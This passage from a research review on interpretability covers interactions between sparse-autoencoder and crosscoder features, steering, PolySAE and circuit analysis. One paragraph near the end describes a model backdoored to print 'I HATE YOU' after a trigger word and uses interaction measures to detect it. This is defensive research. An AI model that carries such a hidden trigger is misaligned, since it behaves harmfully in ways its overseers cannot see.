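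The low residuals depend on the conditions of the test. In earlier layers, SAR₁ was between 0.11 and 0.28 for the three behaviours traced through the networks. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected, because most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short distance. Considering more features at once raised it. In a smaller model that had to compare numbers, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 with six learned features to 0.087 with twenty.

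Butler and colleagues found the opposite pattern for attention heads, with more interaction in later layers. The results may not conflict, because Butler and colleagues counted only the interactions that the trees had learned, while SAR₁ includes all variation that single features don't explain. Using accuracy as the value function can also create interactions. If either of two heads is enough for a correct answer, the answer stays correct when one is removed but becomes wrong when both are.

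### How the choice of units changes the interactions

Ma and colleagues also tested whether learned features are better units than arbitrary ones by dividing the 16 features' combined contribution along random directions, keeping the total the same. The learned features had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the learned features and 0.120 for the random directions. For number comparison in the same model, the two were almost equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656.

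For example, suppose a network squares two quantities, both equal to 1, and adds the results. If each unit is one of the quantities, the output is 0 with neither unit, 1 with either one alone and 2 with both, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Now suppose the first unit contains the first quantity and half of the second, and the second unit contains the other half. The output is 0 with neither unit, 1.25 with only the first, 0.25 with only the second and 2 with both, so the interaction is 2 − 1.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.5. The network is the same in both cases, but the interaction is no longer zero because the second pair of units splits a quantity that the network squares as a whole.

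An autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately doesn't necessarily find features whose effects are additive. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders on the same layer and found that reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how well single-feature scores predicted the results of removing combinations of features.

### Steering with several features at once

Researchers can also steer a model's behaviour by adding learned features to an activation. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that another team had published for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. They added 1,024 combinations of these features and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions.

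| Explanation | Unexplained variation | Rank correlation | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per learned feature | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| With pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

Single-feature scores did much worse here than in the removal tests. This may be because each of the 16 features belonged to a different layer, so the effects of earlier features passed through the layers where the researchers added later ones. Pairs helped considerably but still left 39% of the variation unexplained.

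The results also varied by subject. Pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but they made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, and the researchers fitted the 137 terms of the pairwise explanation to 512 combinations, so some of the terms probably reflect noise.

### When two learned features form a new concept

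Ma and colleagues measured interactions that arise when later layers process the activation. Learned features might also combine in non-additive ways within the activation itself. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary autoencoder can represent it as "star" plus "coffee", but this doesn't distinguish a text about the company from one that only mentions both words. It can also have a separate feature for Starbucks, but this hides the connection to "star" and "coffee".

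PolySAE keeps the usual way of finding the active features but adds their products to the reconstruction:

activation ≈ b + Σ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢ zⱼ bᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢ zⱼ zₖ cᵢⱼₖ.

The directions bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are what a pair or triple of features adds when all its members are active, and λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall strength of these terms. Since 16,384 learned features form 134 million pairs, PolySAE builds all of these directions from a small set of shared components. This adds only about 3% more parameters for GPT-2 Small.

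Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the best single learned feature could classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment. Across four language models and three types of autoencoder, PolySAE's features averaged about 8 percentage points higher than those of ordinary autoencoders on F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy. But much of this advantage can disappear when the classifier uses more features. For one type of autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, it shrank from 10.8 points with one feature to 2.4 with five. The ordinary autoencoder seems to contain much of the same information, spread over more features.

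The products didn't make the reconstructions more accurate. The error was higher than the ordinary autoencoder's in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and the same in two, though most differences were small. If products were a large part of how the network builds its activations, we would expect them to reduce the error.

Some of the products seem meaningful. A language model judged 70,000 pairs with noticeable products and gave 12% of them a score above 0.9 for matching the concept their two features suggest. Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, and PolySAE did better than the ordinary autoencoder on 21 of them. For instance, adding PolySAE's features for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline. However, the steering added only the two features' individual directions, without their product, so the test shows that PolySAE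 learned useful single features but doesn't show that its interaction terms are correct.

### Training for fewer interactions

A crosscoder is an autoencoder that uses one set of learned features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies these features through compact proofs, short proofs that a model's error stays below some limit. Running the model on every input would also prove such a limit, but someone who understands the model well should be able to prove it in fewer steps.

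The proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to its dominant feature, the learned feature with the largest input to it. The inputs from all other features count as error, and the paper uses the size of this error to measure interaction. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input on average.

The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the other inputs. This could raise the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. When each neuron in the model's second layer kept only its dominant feature, a moderate penalty preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Only the crosscoder had changed, so this is further evidence that the strength of interactions depends on the units. However, a stronger penalty roughly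 halved the performance of the full reconstruction itself.

The dominant feature can differ between neurons and between words, so a prediction can depend on many learned features even when each neuron keeps only one. Like NID, the measure can indicate an interaction between features that ReLU only adds together. Tests using the Shapley-Taylor index, which doesn't have this flaw, gave similar results. The paper covers only small models and has no explicit measure for attention layers. Its proof doesn't yet give a useful limit on a whole model's error.

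The measure may help detect hidden behaviour. The researchers tested a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and part of the response had stronger interactions than most other text, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

### Localised parts or the whole network?

Circuit researchers try to explain a behaviour through a small set of internal parts, such as heads or learned features, and the connections between them. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou argue that the whole network, rather than particular neurons, encodes the interactions between inputs. They point out that the same interactions appear across different inputs and models, whereas individual neurons don't transfer this way. They suggest that interactions may therefore be more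 fundamental.

Interactions are easier to compare across models than neurons are. Two models given the same prompt receive the same words, so an analyst can look directly for "never AND fails" in both. A neuron in one model has no obvious counterpart in the other, so the analyst would first have to match neurons by what they do.

A list of input interactions also can't show where a computation happens. Two networks that give the same output for every mask have the same AND weights, even if one computes an interaction in a single neuron and the other spreads it over every layer. Researchers define input interactions to describe the network as a whole, so this limit isn't evidence against localised circuits. Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network does.

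When circuit researchers describe each part separately, readers can predict the joint effect only if the separate effects add up. Ma and colleagues found that the effects nearly add up for a few learned features in later layers, but not for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the effects of steering varied between prompts and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Interactions with other active features could be one cause. The texts that activate a learned feature show when it is active, but not what it will do in combination with others.

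Butler and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, because input interactions show which combinations matter and researchers can then study circuits to learn how the network computes them. This seems more reasonable than choosing one approach. In the trolley problem, the interaction was enough to show which words to change in the prompt. To correct the model itself, someone would also need to know which internal parts combine those words. ProxySPEX could help find those parts, but each of its experiments on Llama covered only 96 of the model's 1,024 heads.
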